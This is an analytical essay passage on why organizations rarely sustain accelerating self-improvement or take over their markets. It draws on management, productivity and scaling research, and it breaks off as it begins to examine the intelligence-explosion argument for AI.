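Yudkowsky's example of an organization that kept a private advantage was Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett ran. It earned higher returns than the economy for decades. Investors could have put hundreds of billions of dollars into it once its record was long enough to rule out luck, but it grew mostly by reinvesting its own profits. Buffett's skill at choosing investments made the company richer every year, but the added wealth did not noticeably improve his skill. Berkshire became one of the largest companies in the world through compound growth without recursion.

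### Is there always a higher level?

Management researchers came to the same problem by asking why some firms stay ahead of others. In the 1990s they began to distinguish what a firm does from its ability to change what it does, which they call a dynamic capability. Winter, in *Understanding Dynamic Capabilities*, defines ordinary or "zero-level" capabilities as those that let a firm make a living in the short term. Dynamic capabilities extend, modify or create the ordinary ones. A hospital's ability to treat patients well is an ordinary capability, and a routine for finding and adopting better treatments is a dynamic one. Ordinary and dynamic capabilities correspond to Engelbart's A and B.

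In *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, Zollo and Winter trace such routines to three processes that develop together. People accumulate experience, more or less automatically. They discuss it until they can explain why something worked. And they write down what they learned, in a manual or a piece of software, so that others can use it. The second and third take deliberate effort, and staff on a busy hospital ward may never find time for them. They may have handled a hundred difficult admissions, but they can't change their procedure systematically until somebody has compared those cases.

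Collis (1994) pointed out in *How Valuable are Organizational Capabilities?* that organizational capabilities can give a firm a lasting advantage, but they can also erode, be replaced by a rival's substitute or, above all, be overtaken by a rival's higher-order capability of the "learning to learn" kind. A firm that is good at developing new products can lose to one that is good at improving how it develops them, which can lose in turn to one that is good at improving its methods of improvement. Because there is always a higher level, explaining why a firm stays ahead leads to an infinite regress.

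This is a problem for predictions about firms as well as for theory. If a leader falls behind, one can always say that its rival had a capability one level higher, and unless that capability can be measured beforehand, the explanation fits every outcome. Even if there is always a higher level, the firm that climbs fastest won't necessarily get runaway gains. If each level makes the level below it 20% more effective, the additions shrink as they did for the optimizing compiler, and all the higher levels together add only 25%.

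Winter answered the regress with an argument about cost. A capability consists of a regular pattern of activity, such as a permanent product development department, and a firm has to spend money to create and maintain it. Firms can also change without one, through what he calls ad hoc problem solving, in which people deal with a difficulty when it arises and then go back to their jobs. Whether a higher-level capability is worth having depends on how its costs and returns compare with those of ad hoc problem solving.

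A hypothetical hospital has a testing team that costs $1 million a year and finds improvements worth $3 million a year. A second team, which studies how to test better, also costs $1 million. It makes the first team 20% more effective, which is worth only $600,000, so it loses money. In a hospital group with three times as many patients, the same improvements are worth three times as much, so the second team adds $1.8 million and pays for itself. A third $1 million team that made the second 20% more effective would add only $360,000, so it would lose money even in the larger group.

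In this example the regress ends at the second level, or the first in a smaller organization. Winter concluded that the same costs and benefits decide the level at which firms in an industry actually compete. Engelbart thought C activity was so rare because it looks wasteful, but Winter's conclusion suggests that for many organizations it may really be wasteful, at least as a permanent activity. The small hospital could hire a statistician once, for $1 million, and keep most of the $600,000 a year for as long as the better method lasts. That would be a good investment, but an organization that does this raises its rate of improvement only once.

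With Engelbart's bootstrapping, the second team would use its better tests on its own work, so nobody would need to pay for a third team. But the second team would still have less and less left to find.

### Have the leading firms sped up?

If some organizations do get better at improving, we would expect to find them among the most productive firms, and their productivity growth should speed up over time. Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, compared the most productive firms with all others in *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019). They used company accounts from 24 countries and left out firms with fewer than about 20 employees. They defined the global frontier as the 5% of firms with the highest productivity in each industry each year. These firms, which include Google, Apple, Samsung and BMW, are three to four times as productive as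 the others.

Between 2001 and 2013, value added per worker grew by about 2.8% a year in frontier manufacturing firms and 0.6% in other manufacturing firms. In services, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. Higher markups, meaning prices further above cost, explain less than a third of the widening gap in services and little of it in manufacturing. The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* updated the comparison to cover 2003 to 2020 and again found a widening gap.

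The gap between firms can widen even if no firm accelerates. A firm growing at a steady 2.8% leaves a firm growing at 0.6% further behind every year. The gap can also widen because the firms behind have become slower at catching up, and Andrews and colleagues found strong signs of this. Firms far below the frontier usually grow faster than those close to it, since they have more to copy. This effect weakened by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, mostly before the financial crisis.

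Some of Andrews and colleagues' results do look as if being ahead helps a firm get further ahead. In IT services, the top 2% of firms pulled away from the rest of the top 5% by a further 3.4% a year in labor productivity, and firms had become more likely to stay at the frontier once they reached it. They link the widening gap to digital products, which cost almost nothing to copy and often become more useful as more people use them, so a few firms end up with most of the customers. This lets a firm earn more from an improvement, but the firm may be no better at finding the next one.

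The set of frontier firms also changes a good deal each year, though most newcomers come from just below the frontier. The 2.8% is therefore the growth of the group's average, and any one company in it may have grown at a different rate. The gap remains when Andrews and colleagues rank firms by their average over three years, so it is not just luck in a single year. But three years is a short time for judging whether an organization is getting better at improving. An earlier OECD study found that frontier firms are typically younger than others. If firms reached the frontier through practice at improving, one would expect them to be older, although a young company's founders may have practiced elsewhere.

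*The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) combines government statistics with the accounts of listed manufacturers from 1987 to 2022. Output per hour in U.S. manufacturing grew by about 3.5% a year until 2007 and hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. The top 10% of firms in each industry slowed down along with the rest, whether ranked by number of employees or by revenue. The slowdown also reached the industries that had been growing fastest, such as computers and electronics.

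When Lashkari and Pearce instead ranked firms by productivity, as the OECD economists had, the leaders kept growing after 2010 while the rest stagnated. But in the industries that had been growing fast, even these leaders grew substantially more slowly than before. Only the leaders in the other industries sped up, and only when the productivity measure accounted for equipment and materials as well as labor. The most productive firms tend to be small, and they keep their position for less time than the largest firms do.

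By Winter's reasoning, large firms have the most to gain from a permanent capability for improving how they improve, because they can apply each result to more work. They are also the firms that stay near the top long enough to benefit. So their slowdown is stronger evidence against the idea that organizations get better at improving with practice than continued growth in a changing group of small firms is for it.

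Large firms slowed down even though research spending per worker and per dollar of sales was higher in 2022 than in 1987, among leaders and followers alike. Additional research spending was raising productivity by less. Lashkari and Pearce estimated how much an industry's productivity rises with its research spending, and their estimate for 1987 to 2022 was a third to a half lower than their estimate for the years up to 2006. The decline was less consistent for individual firms, and it was smaller when Lashkari and Pearce accounted for changes that affected all firms at once.

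They take this to mean that ideas are getting harder to find, but acknowledge that the faster aging of ideas, which Ando and colleagues found, could also explain it. Either way, the productivity figures combine a firm's skill at improving with the difficulty of what it is trying to improve. A company may have learned to run its laboratories much better over thirty years and still get less from each dollar of research, because the remaining problems became harder more quickly than the company became better at solving them. Its managers could then be right that they are better at improving than their predecessors were, but the next round of research can draw only on the results.

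## How much does slow feedback hold organizations back?

An organization can build on a result only after somebody has noticed it and worked out what caused it. A hospital that reorganizes its surgical wards in January may not see fewer readmissions until autumn. By then it has also hired new surgeons, replaced its records software and been through a bad flu season. Its managers can learn little about the effect of the reorganization by comparing this year with last year, and they have no identical hospital that kept its old wards to compare with instead.

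In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen takes this to its extreme by imagining a company whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its people make millions or billions of decisions over the years, such as which store to rent and which applicant to hire, and have only that one fact by which to judge them all. If the company fails, the cause might be the accountant, too little research, the wrong city for the headquarters or a war abroad. Working out how much each action contributed to a later outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

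Branwen sees no general solution except an evolutionary one. If many companies act one way and many act another, the better decisions will be more common among the survivors. He calls this horrifically expensive and slow, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose that a decision cuts a company's yearly risk of failure from 10% to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of that one decision after a year, by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would have to follow about 13,500 companies that had made it and 13,500 similar ones that had not. The total of 27,000 is about as many as all the listed North American companies that Daepp and colleagues followed over sixty years.

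Real companies get far more feedback than this, since they see their sales every week and hear from angry customers. But early measures may be misleading. A call center can count calls per hour immediately, and learn only years later that hurried calls drove customers away. Branwen notes that people become experts through repeated practice, with quick feedback on objective outcomes, in surroundings that don't change, which are conditions that chess players have and hospital managers mostly lack.

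### The capability trap

Slow feedback does more harm when the first results point to the wrong conclusion. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how this happens, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from cars to telecommunications. A team's output depends on its working hours and its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Working 20% longer might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. An hour spent finding out why a machine makes bad parts produces nothing that day, but may raise the output of every hour afterward. Capability also erodes without upkeep, because machines wear out and procedures go out of date.

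Suppose each person in a factory team works 40 hours a week, 36 on production and 4 on maintenance and improvement. Those 4 hours are just enough to offset erosion of 1% a month. The table shows how the team's output would change if it stopped maintenance and improvement, or doubled the time spent on them to 8 hours and each hour remained as effective.

| Months after the change | No time for improvement | Twice as much time for improvement |
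|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11% | −11% |
| 6 | +5% | −6% |
| 12 | −2% | −1% |
| 24 | −13% | +8% |
| 36 | −23% | +16% |

A manager who judges the two policies after six months will keep the bad one and drop the good one. The policies look about the same after a year, and the good one's advantage becomes obvious only in the second year. Real delays vary. Repenning and Sterman cite studies in which improving the yield of simple machines took a few months, while improving product development took several years or more.

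The trap begins when output falls short of a target and managers press people to produce more. People first give up their breaks and work late. When they can't work any more hours, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises at once because the machines take months to deteriorate. When they do, output falls short again, managers press harder, and people have even less time to fix the problems.

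The managers also misread what happened. In one example, a target requires six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by wasting less time and four by cutting improvement work. The managers see the six extra hours but not where they came from, so they conclude that pressure works and that there was three times as much slack as there really was. Workers make the error harder to catch when they hide their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects, hoping that somebody else's would come to light first. Companies then promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people tend to favor others like themselves.

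The same loop can also run upward. Higher capability frees time, and a team that spends this time on improvement raises its capability again, which is an ordinary form of recursive self-improvement. Repenning and Sterman saw this in a few successful programs, whose leaders deliberately put the hours saved back into improvement. In most of the organizations they studied, the loop ran downward. They developed their theory from two programs at one carmaker and then saw the same pattern almost everywhere they looked. This suggests that the pattern is common, but researchers who already have a theory tend to find cases that fit it, and Repenning and Sterman did not measure how often the loop runs downward.

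### How Analog Devices improved its way into a layoff

At Analog Devices, an American chip maker, improvements led to further improvements for a while. Its chief executive, Ray Stata, had introduced quality methods in 1983, but three years later the company had made little progress. It then hired a quality consultant, Arthur Schneiderman, and began a company-wide program in 1987.

Schneiderman noticed that when firms used these methods well, defects halved at regular intervals. A team lists the causes of a defect, removes the largest, checks that this worked, then moves on to the next. In a typical case from Schneiderman's *Relationship of Half-life to the Experience Curve*, the largest cause accounts for 30% of the remaining defects in each cycle, and a cycle takes four months. After eight months 49% of the defects remain, so the half-life is about eight months. New teams need several cycles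 to become proficient, and their first half-lives can be much longer. This is a small case of getting better at improving, but it ends when the half-life settles at a constant value.

The half-life varied with the kind of work, and Schneiderman's *The Half-life/Complexity Matrix* gives averages of one month for the simplest processes and 22 months for the most complex. After two years, a process with a 22-month half-life would still have 47% of its defects, while one with a one-month half-life would have almost none. Involving other departments or companies slowed improvement two to three times as much as technical difficulty did. Stata (1989) likewise wrote in *Organizational Learning* that the time each cycle takes depends largely on an organization's complexity and bureaucracy. Schneiderman sorted the processes by his own judgment and warns that many organizations improve much more slowly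 than his figures suggest.

*Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) describes what happened next. By July 1990, faulty chips had fallen from 500 to 50 per million shipped, halving about once a year. The share of chips that worked when they came out of production had risen from 26% to 51%, and production time had fallen from 15 weeks to 8. But the share price had dropped from $24 to about $6 by that November, and the company made its first layoffs, cutting nearly 12% of its jobs.

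The factories had improved much faster than the rest of the company. They could now make roughly twice as many chips. But product development, which takes years to show results, had not sped up, so the company had too few new products to fill the extra capacity. Better quality didn't bring in enough customers either, because rivals were adopting the same methods.

Analog's pricing made matters worse, because it set prices at a little over twice what a chip cost to make. Between 1985 and 1989 the manufacturing cost per chip fell by about 16% and prices fell with it, but the cost per chip of research, sales and management fell by only 9%, and operating profit per chip fell by 45%. An industry recession also hurt, though Analog did worse than the industry as a whole.

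The layoffs then stopped the program. The number of improvement teams had been growing steadily, but afterward, Schneiderman said, employees held back because they were afraid of improving themselves out of a job. Two years after its peak of 96%, on-time delivery had fallen to 89%, and defects were still at 50 per million.

Differences in the speed of feedback helped cause the imbalance. Schneiderman and his colleagues spent much of their time on projects likely to succeed early, because most employees wanted to see results before they committed themselves. The factories therefore got the most help, while product development engineers got little and remained skeptical. A company can improve quickly where it sees results quickly and still be held back by work whose results take longer to appear.

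Analog was probably better off for having begun the program. Sterman and colleagues simulated the company without it, and by the start of 1991 revenue was more than 80% below the level in their main simulation. That figure depends on how fast they assumed rivals would improve. The real company had largely recovered by 1993 and had begun a second round of improvement, with more emphasis on product development.

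### Start-ups that could test everything

If slow feedback is the main limit, organizations that get fast feedback should outperform the rest by more each year. Websites are a good place to look, because companies can run A/B tests on them, showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and comparing what they do. An A/B test largely solves the credit assignment problem for the change being tested, because the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they saw.

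Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed 35,918 technology start-ups from April 2015 to July 2018. They combined weekly estimates of each site's page views with records of the software it ran, which showed when a start-up had installed an A/B testing tool. About 17% installed one at some point.

Koning and colleagues compared start-ups before and after they adopted a testing tool. Page views were about 12% higher after adoption, allowing for the other web software the start-ups were adding, and 8.5% higher allowing also for each start-up's own growth trend. The gap between start-ups with a tool and those without one was many times larger, but mostly because they were different companies to begin with. Adopters also introduced 9% to 18% more new products. They were slightly more likely both to reach 100,000 page views in a week and to have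 none. Those with none were mostly younger start-ups, which may have learned sooner that their idea was no good.

A one-time gain of about 10% is not the growing advantage that the feedback argument predicts. Koning and colleagues also traced the effect quarter by quarter in the 4,645 start-ups that adopted a tool during the study. Page views showed no upward trend in the year before adoption. The effect took about a year to appear after adoption and was then about 8%, although a single test can give an answer within days or weeks. The chart ends six quarters after adoption, which is too early to show whether the advantage kept widening.

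The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), reports a much larger improvement, of 30% to 100% after a year of use. In the earlier version, controlling for other software cut the estimate by about three quarters, so the result evidently depends heavily on how one separates the effect of testing from growing companies' tendency to buy more tools. The start-ups chose whether to test, and the researchers could not see which tests they ran. Even a 100% gain in the first year would not show whether the second year brought another gain.

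The start-ups' behavior is some reason to doubt that testing gave them an advantage that grew every year. In December 2017, Optimizely, the most widely used testing tool, ended its free plan, and hundreds of start-ups stopped using the tool. If they had been gaining such an advantage, they would probably have paid, unless they were very short of money or didn't know what testing was doing for them. In the Duke University press release *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), Hasan says that small start-ups without funding could benefit most from testing but use it least. Only 13% of them test, compared with 25% of those with investors.

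Testing can only select among ideas people already have, and most ideas fail. Easier testing seems to encourage people to propose more of them. At the meal-kit company Blue Apron, one or two teams used to run one or two tests a quarter. Once the company had a testing system, it always had at least ten tests running. This is a loop of a kind, since better testing led to more testing, but even a company that tests everything eventually finds most of the easy improvements to its existing pages.

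### A steel mill that doubled its output

Factories that repeat one process all day also get quick feedback, and at least one has been observed for much longer than the start-ups. *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2014) studied a steel mill that doubled its output over twelve years while running around the clock and making the same product with almost unchanged equipment. The mill had fewer stoppages, ran more rounds of production and got more steel from each. Investment and an incentive plan explain some of the gain but leave a large part unexplained, which Hendel and Spiegel attribute to continual small experiments, such as changing how scrap enters the furnace or when workers do a particular task.

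Doubling in twelve years is growth of about 6% a year, a high rate for a plant that hardly changed. This suggests that when workers quickly see the effect of each adjustment, improvement can continue for a long time before diminishing returns stop it. But the gains were gradual and didn't lead to runaway growth. The mill was also an unusually favorable case because it had one product, one process and thousands of comparable runs, while a hospital's managers can't repeat a year under the same conditions.

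### Speed and ceiling

Schneiderman's half-lives separate how fast an organization improves from how far it can improve. In the version Sterman and colleagues used, a process starts with D₀ defects and has a minimum, Dmin, that this kind of improvement cannot get below. Each month, improvement removes a share φ of the defects above the minimum, where φ is the improvement per cycle times the number of cycles per month. Shorter cycles therefore raise φ but do not change Dmin.

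Their model also allows for erosion, in which a share η of the lost ground returns each month as staff and equipment change. Defects then settle where improvement and erosion balance. If the whole workforce takes part in the program, that level is

D = (φ · Dmin + η · D₀) / (φ + η)

The next table applies this to a process that starts with 1,000 defects per million and has a minimum of 100.

| Half-life without erosion | Defects after two years, no erosion | Eventual defects, no erosion | Eventual defects, 2% erosion a month |
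|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| 4 months | 114 | 100 | 193 |
| 8 months | 213 | 100 | 269 |
| 22 months | 523 | 100 | 449 |

Without erosion, slow feedback only delays improvement, and the slowest process eventually improves as much as the fastest. With erosion, slow feedback also limits how much a process can improve. The 22-month process never removes more than about 60% of its avoidable defects, because old problems return almost as fast as the team can solve new ones. Erosion probably affects most organizations, since people leave and products change.

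A shorter cycle time doesn't by itself change the multiplier, k, but slow feedback can lower k, for example through the capability trap. In the factory team's example, extra time for improvement produces a gain only after about thirteen months. If managers give up after six, there is no first gain to lead to others, so k is effectively zero. With faster feedback, they would see the gain before giving up, which could raise k as far as the value that the improvements themselves support. If that value is 0.5, the gains still die out, only sooner. Faster testing can't raise k above 1 unless each improvement also makes the next one larger or easier to find.

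## Why do the best organizations not copy themselves and take over?

An organization whose improvement levels off could still take over its field by copying itself. A hospital that became twice as good as its neighbors could open a second hospital run the same way, then a third, until most patients went to one of its hospitals.

The best organizations have plenty of room to take over, because firms that make the same thing differ widely in productivity. *What Determines Productivity* (Syverson, 2010) compares plants within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries by total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor, machinery and materials used. In the average industry, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. In China and India, the ratio was more than five to one.

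Productivity gaps between American manufacturing plants in the same industry have widened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* gives figures for 86 industries from 1987 to 2021. In 1987, the plant at the 75th percentile of the average industry had total factor productivity about 59% higher than the plant at the 25th, and by 2021 the difference was 70%. Weighting plants by size gives a smaller increase, from 58% to 63%.

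Total factor productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so part of the gap between plants may come from better workers or newer machines that the statistics miss. Individual leads also fade. In the studies Syverson reviews, a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its lead from one year to the next, which would leave 8% to 33% after five years. The true fading is probably slower, because data errors may make a plant look exceptional in a single year. The gap between good and bad plants remains even as individual plants change places. More productive plants are more likely to survive, but they don't fill their industries with plants like themselves.

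### Variation, selection and copying

Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asks why today's businesses are not all descendants of one superb company of fifty years ago. Evolution requires variation, selection, and replication, in which survivors produce others like themselves. Companies vary, and markets select among them, but Branwen argues that companies can't replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical cells, but a division that a large company spins off may be quite unlike its parent, and a company that it buys keeps its old character. Much of what employees know about working together is habit that nobody has written down, so it is hard to copy. Software doesn't have this problem, since every copy of a game-playing program such as AlphaZero plays as well as the original. This could matter for firms whose workers are AI systems.

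A company with 1% of its industry would have to grow almost 10% a year faster than everyone else to hold half of it within fifty years. If it grew 5% a year faster, it would need 94 years. The fact that no single company has taken over is therefore weaker evidence that the best organizations don't copy themselves than the gaps between plants, which should have narrowed as the better plants multiplied.

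Copying has a multiplier of its own. Suppose each good hospital founds three others, and one in four of these turns out as good as its founder. Each good hospital then leaves an average of k = 0.75 good successors, and the line dies out after about four good hospitals, counting the first. If half of the new hospitals turned out as good, k would be 1.5, and the line would spread until there were too few patients for more hospitals. A fairly small gain in the accuracy of copying can therefore turn a handful of good hospitals into a takeover.

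Branwen argues that when a culture's practices change quickly and selection happens rarely, selection can at best remove harmful changes, because there isn't time for good ones to build up. This probably applies to companies too, since bankruptcy is rare and slow, while a company's practices can change whenever a manager leaves, as they did in the Indian weaving plants.

Branwen also suggests that, apart from new technology, the average company is little more efficient than it was fifty years ago. This is an impression, and it is hard to separate a company's skill from the technology it has learned to use.

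### Toyota in California

In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a car factory in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. Toyota ran it under the name NUMMI. Most of the workers came from the old plant, and the same union represented them. Toyota sent several hundred of the new team and group leaders to Japan for training and brought Japanese trainers to California.

In their 1990 book *The Machine That Changed the World*, James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos compared NUMMI with Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts.

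| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | about 130 | 45 | 45 |
| Average stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

By this comparison, NUMMI matched Takaoka on defects and closed 12 hours of the 15-hour gap between the two companies' plants. Framingham is a different factory from the old Fremont plant, so the figures don't show exactly how much Fremont improved. Still, they count against the simplest version of Branwen's argument, since an organization can reproduce most of its way of working on another continent, with people who had worked for a very different company.

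NUMMI didn't lead to more copies, however. GM owned half of it and could send managers there to learn, but GM's other plants were slow to adopt the methods. Its plant in Van Nuys tried them in the late 1980s, met resistance from many workers and closed in 1992. Toyota had experienced people to send to NUMMI and full control over how it ran, while the GM managers who came back from Fremont were a few people in a large company with its own habits. NUMMI gained Toyota's ability to make cars but not its ability to found other factories that make them equally well, and an organization would need both abilities to take over.

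### Exact copies and purchased companies

The chip maker Intel tried to make copying as mechanical as possible. When it moved a production process to a new factory, that factory used to produce a smaller share of working chips than the one that had developed the process, and it took a long time to catch up. Intel then adopted a rule called Copy Exactly. Engineers had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to fine details of the equipment and piping, unless this was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming advantage. The Intel engineer Chris McDonald reported in 1998 that factories set up under the rule matched the original's results almost from the start.

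The rule also stops a factory from trying an improvement on its own, because all the factories have to change together. Evolution needs variation as well as accurate copying, and Intel gave up some variation to copy more accurately. It also copied its factories rather than the teams that develop new processes. Having identical factories did not help when Intel fell years behind schedule with one generation of chips in the late 2010s.

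Franchises copy at a smaller scale, with a brand's owner selling other people the right to run an outlet by its methods. A 2012 study by Winter and three colleagues found that outlets of a large American franchise were more likely to fail if they strayed from the standard range of products. The brand's owner may not know which of its methods matter, so an outlet that changes one may lose a benefit nobody had noticed.

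Buying a company is the quickest way to grow, but it copies less of the buyer's organization. The economists Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce found in 2016 that mergers and acquisitions raised markups at American manufacturing plants, with little sign of higher productivity. Some skills do carry over. Syverson and three colleagues found that Japanese cotton mills bought about a century ago became more productive and more profitable under more profitable owners, mainly because the new managers matched production to demand and kept less unsold stock. The purchased mills were already about as good at spinning as the buyers' own, so the buyers only had to improve the planning.

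### Where copying has worked

American retailing comes closest to being taken over by organizations that copy themselves. Between 1987 and 2017, it went from many small firms to a few large national ones, according to *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (2023). Smith and Ocampo (2025), in *The Evolution of US Retail Concentration*, attribute most of the rise in national concentration to firms entering new local markets, which usually means opening or buying more stores.

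Productivity gaps between retail stores changed as the copying argument predicts. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) found that the gap between stores at the bottom and in the middle widened when every store counts equally, but the gaps in the middle of the range narrowed when stores are weighted by number of employees. More and more people were working in chain stores of similar productivity, while many weak small stores stayed open.

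A store is easier to copy than a hospital or a research laboratory because its tasks are simpler, customers in different towns want much the same things, and head office can handle buying, pricing and software for all the stores. A retail chain therefore repeats its daily work, Engelbart's A activity, in every store and keeps the work of improving it in one place. By Winter's reasoning, a chain with more stores can at least afford to spend more on improvement.

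The loop did not produce runaway growth. Productivity growth was high while the chains consolidated in the 2000s but fell in the 2010s, which *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* calls a period of stagnation. New stores drove the growth in the 1980s and 1990s, and existing stores became more important later. Opening copies of a good store raises average productivity only while there are worse stores left to replace.

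### Companies and cities

A company that grows also has to coordinate more people. The physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues have studied how size affects companies by comparing them with cities. They fit a power law, Y = cN^β, where N is size, Y is some output and c is a constant. If β is 1, output rises in proportion to size. A larger city produces more per person if β is above 1 and less if β is below 1.

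In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) found that wages and patents scale with city population with exponents above 1, while roads and cables scale with exponents below 1. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, Zhang, Kempes, West and colleagues (2021) estimated scaling exponents for 31,553 American and 3,160 Chinese listed companies, measuring size by assets.

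| Output | β | Change per person, or per dollar of assets, when size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in US cities | 1.12 | +9% |
| New patents in US cities | 1.27 | +21% |
| Road surface in German cities | 0.83 | −11% |
| Net income of US companies | 0.85 | −10% |
| Net income of Chinese companies | 0.83 | −11% |

If income pays for growth, these exponents determine whether growth speeds up. In the model Bettencourt and colleagues use, a city with β above 1 grows faster than exponentially and would reach an infinite population at a definite date. Real cities run short of resources first, so they would need major innovations at shorter and shorter intervals to keep growing.

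In the model for companies, assets grow by the company's net income plus whatever it borrows. American listed companies fund about half of their assets with debt, so each dollar of income adds about two dollars of assets. Larger companies earn less income per dollar of assets, so they grow at a slower rate. A company with $10 billion in assets grows at about a third the rate of one with $10 million. The average company's assets rise roughly as the 5.8th power of its age, so growth is very fast at first and the percentage growth rate halves every time the company's age doubles.

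The market as a whole keeps growing exponentially, unlike the average company. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because young, fast-growing companies replace old ones. If so, an economy can keep improving without any one organization doing so for long.

In an early account of this work, *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die*, West (2011) described preliminary results in which large companies stopped growing at around half a trillion dollars, as animals stop growing at their adult size. He blamed bureaucracy, and thought companies began to lose their early creativity at between 50 and 100 employees. The later paper found no sign of a maximum size. It also does not establish why income lags behind assets. The cause could be internal structure, strong competition or the limited size of the market.

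### Problems with the scaling laws

The contrast with cities is weaker than it looks. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) reanalyzed output in 366 American metropolitan areas and found the same exponent as Bettencourt's team, 1.12. The power law accounted for 96% of the variation in total output. But large cities produce more in total because they have more people, and the same kind of fit would account for 94% even if output per person had nothing to do with size. For output per person, the power law accounted for only 24% of the variation. Its predictions were off by about 26%, compared with about 30% for guessing the same figure for every city.

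Other curves fit equally well, including one in which output per person levels off in large cities. Shalizi also found that the effect of size vanished after he controlled for the share of each city's output that came from four industries, including finance and professional services. Large cities may be richer because specialists who need many customers gather there. *Evidence for localization and urbanization economies in urban scaling* (2019) similarly found that, within industries, output was roughly proportional to the number of workers.

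A comparison of large and small cities also doesn't show what happens when one city grows. *Scaling trajectories of cities* (Keuschnigg, 2019) followed 73 Swedish labor markets from 1990 to 2012. Larger ones had higher wages per person in any given year, but wages reliably rose faster than population over time only in the dominant cities. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026) found that rents and commuting distances rose faster with size than pay did across 102 Australian urban areas, which would limit how large a city can usefully become.

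Some of these criticisms also apply to companies. Large companies have larger incomes, so a good fit between total income and total assets means little. Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that the return on owners' money falls with size in both countries. However, their main analysis covers only companies with positive income, and assets measure how much a company owns rather than how well it works. The finding that large companies grow more slowly in percentage terms therefore seems sounder than any explanation of it, or than the claim that cities don't slow down in the same way.

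### Death rates and age

An organization that could faithfully copy its strengths from one generation of staff to the next should also last, yet among the listed companies that Daepp and colleagues followed, old ones were about as likely to disappear as young ones. Their half-life was between 10 and 12 years, counting companies that were still alive when the data ended. Leaving those out gives about seven years, which is too short because it omits the longest-lived companies.

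A company's risk of disappearing isn't perfectly constant. Fewer companies disappeared in their first years on the stock market than a constant rate would predict, perhaps because they had just raised money from investors, and companies that were larger when they entered the data lasted longer. Daepp and colleagues also calculated that, at a constant rate, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would survive a century and none would survive two, yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years.

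Other researchers dispute that the death rate is constant. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) rejects a constant rate because several studies have found that it falls with age. Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, argue that it falls for 20 to 30 years and then rises, as it does in people. Their evidence for the early decline comes from groups of more than 500,000 American start-ups. Their evidence for the later rise comes from 53 companies that had left the index of the 100 largest British listed companies, and all 53 had ended through failure, merger or takeover. In a sample without survivors, the death rate must rise steeply at the end, when the last few companies disappear, so this sample is weak evidence about old companies in general.

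Start-ups may become less likely to fail as they age because they learn, but the same pattern would appear if the weak ones simply failed early and the strong ones remained. None of the studies found old companies becoming so safe that they could gradually take over the economy.

### Other reasons for the absence of a takeover

Many people who run organizations don't want to expand them. The economists Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley found in 2011 that most people who start small businesses in the United States have little desire to make them large. Universities gain prestige by turning applicants away, so a famous one has little reason to open twenty copies of itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a takeover would need only one capable organization that wanted to expand, and among thousands of firms there are surely some.

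Competition law can stop a dominant firm from buying its rivals, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil. These limits matter in a few concentrated industries, but they can't explain the wide gaps between firms in industries where none is close to dominance. American law also generally lets a firm win customers by being better.

Imitation by rivals explains why a particular leader doesn't stay ahead, but it must be slow or inaccurate, because the gaps between plants are large. Toyota let competitors tour its factories for decades, and they still took years to catch up. The difficulty of copying protects a leader from its rivals, but it also keeps the leader from copying itself.

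Organizations that copy themselves successfully eventually stop, and the best explanation is that their markets are limited. A chain that starts with ten stores and doubles every three years has more than 5,000 after 27 years, and few towns are left without one. To keep growing, it can take customers from chains that are nearly as good, which is slow and expensive, or enter another business, where much of what it has learned to copy is no longer useful.

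## Could an AI avoid these limits by changing its own cognition?

A retail chain can open nearly identical stores, but it can't copy its best managers, and they think with the same kind of brain as everyone else. An AI is software, so it can be copied exactly, and someone, perhaps the AI itself, can change the parts that do its thinking. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

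### The argument in five premises

Later writers supplied steps that Good had skipped. With their additions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Designing minds is itself a cognitive task, so better minds can do it better.
2. People will build an AI that does this task better than they do.
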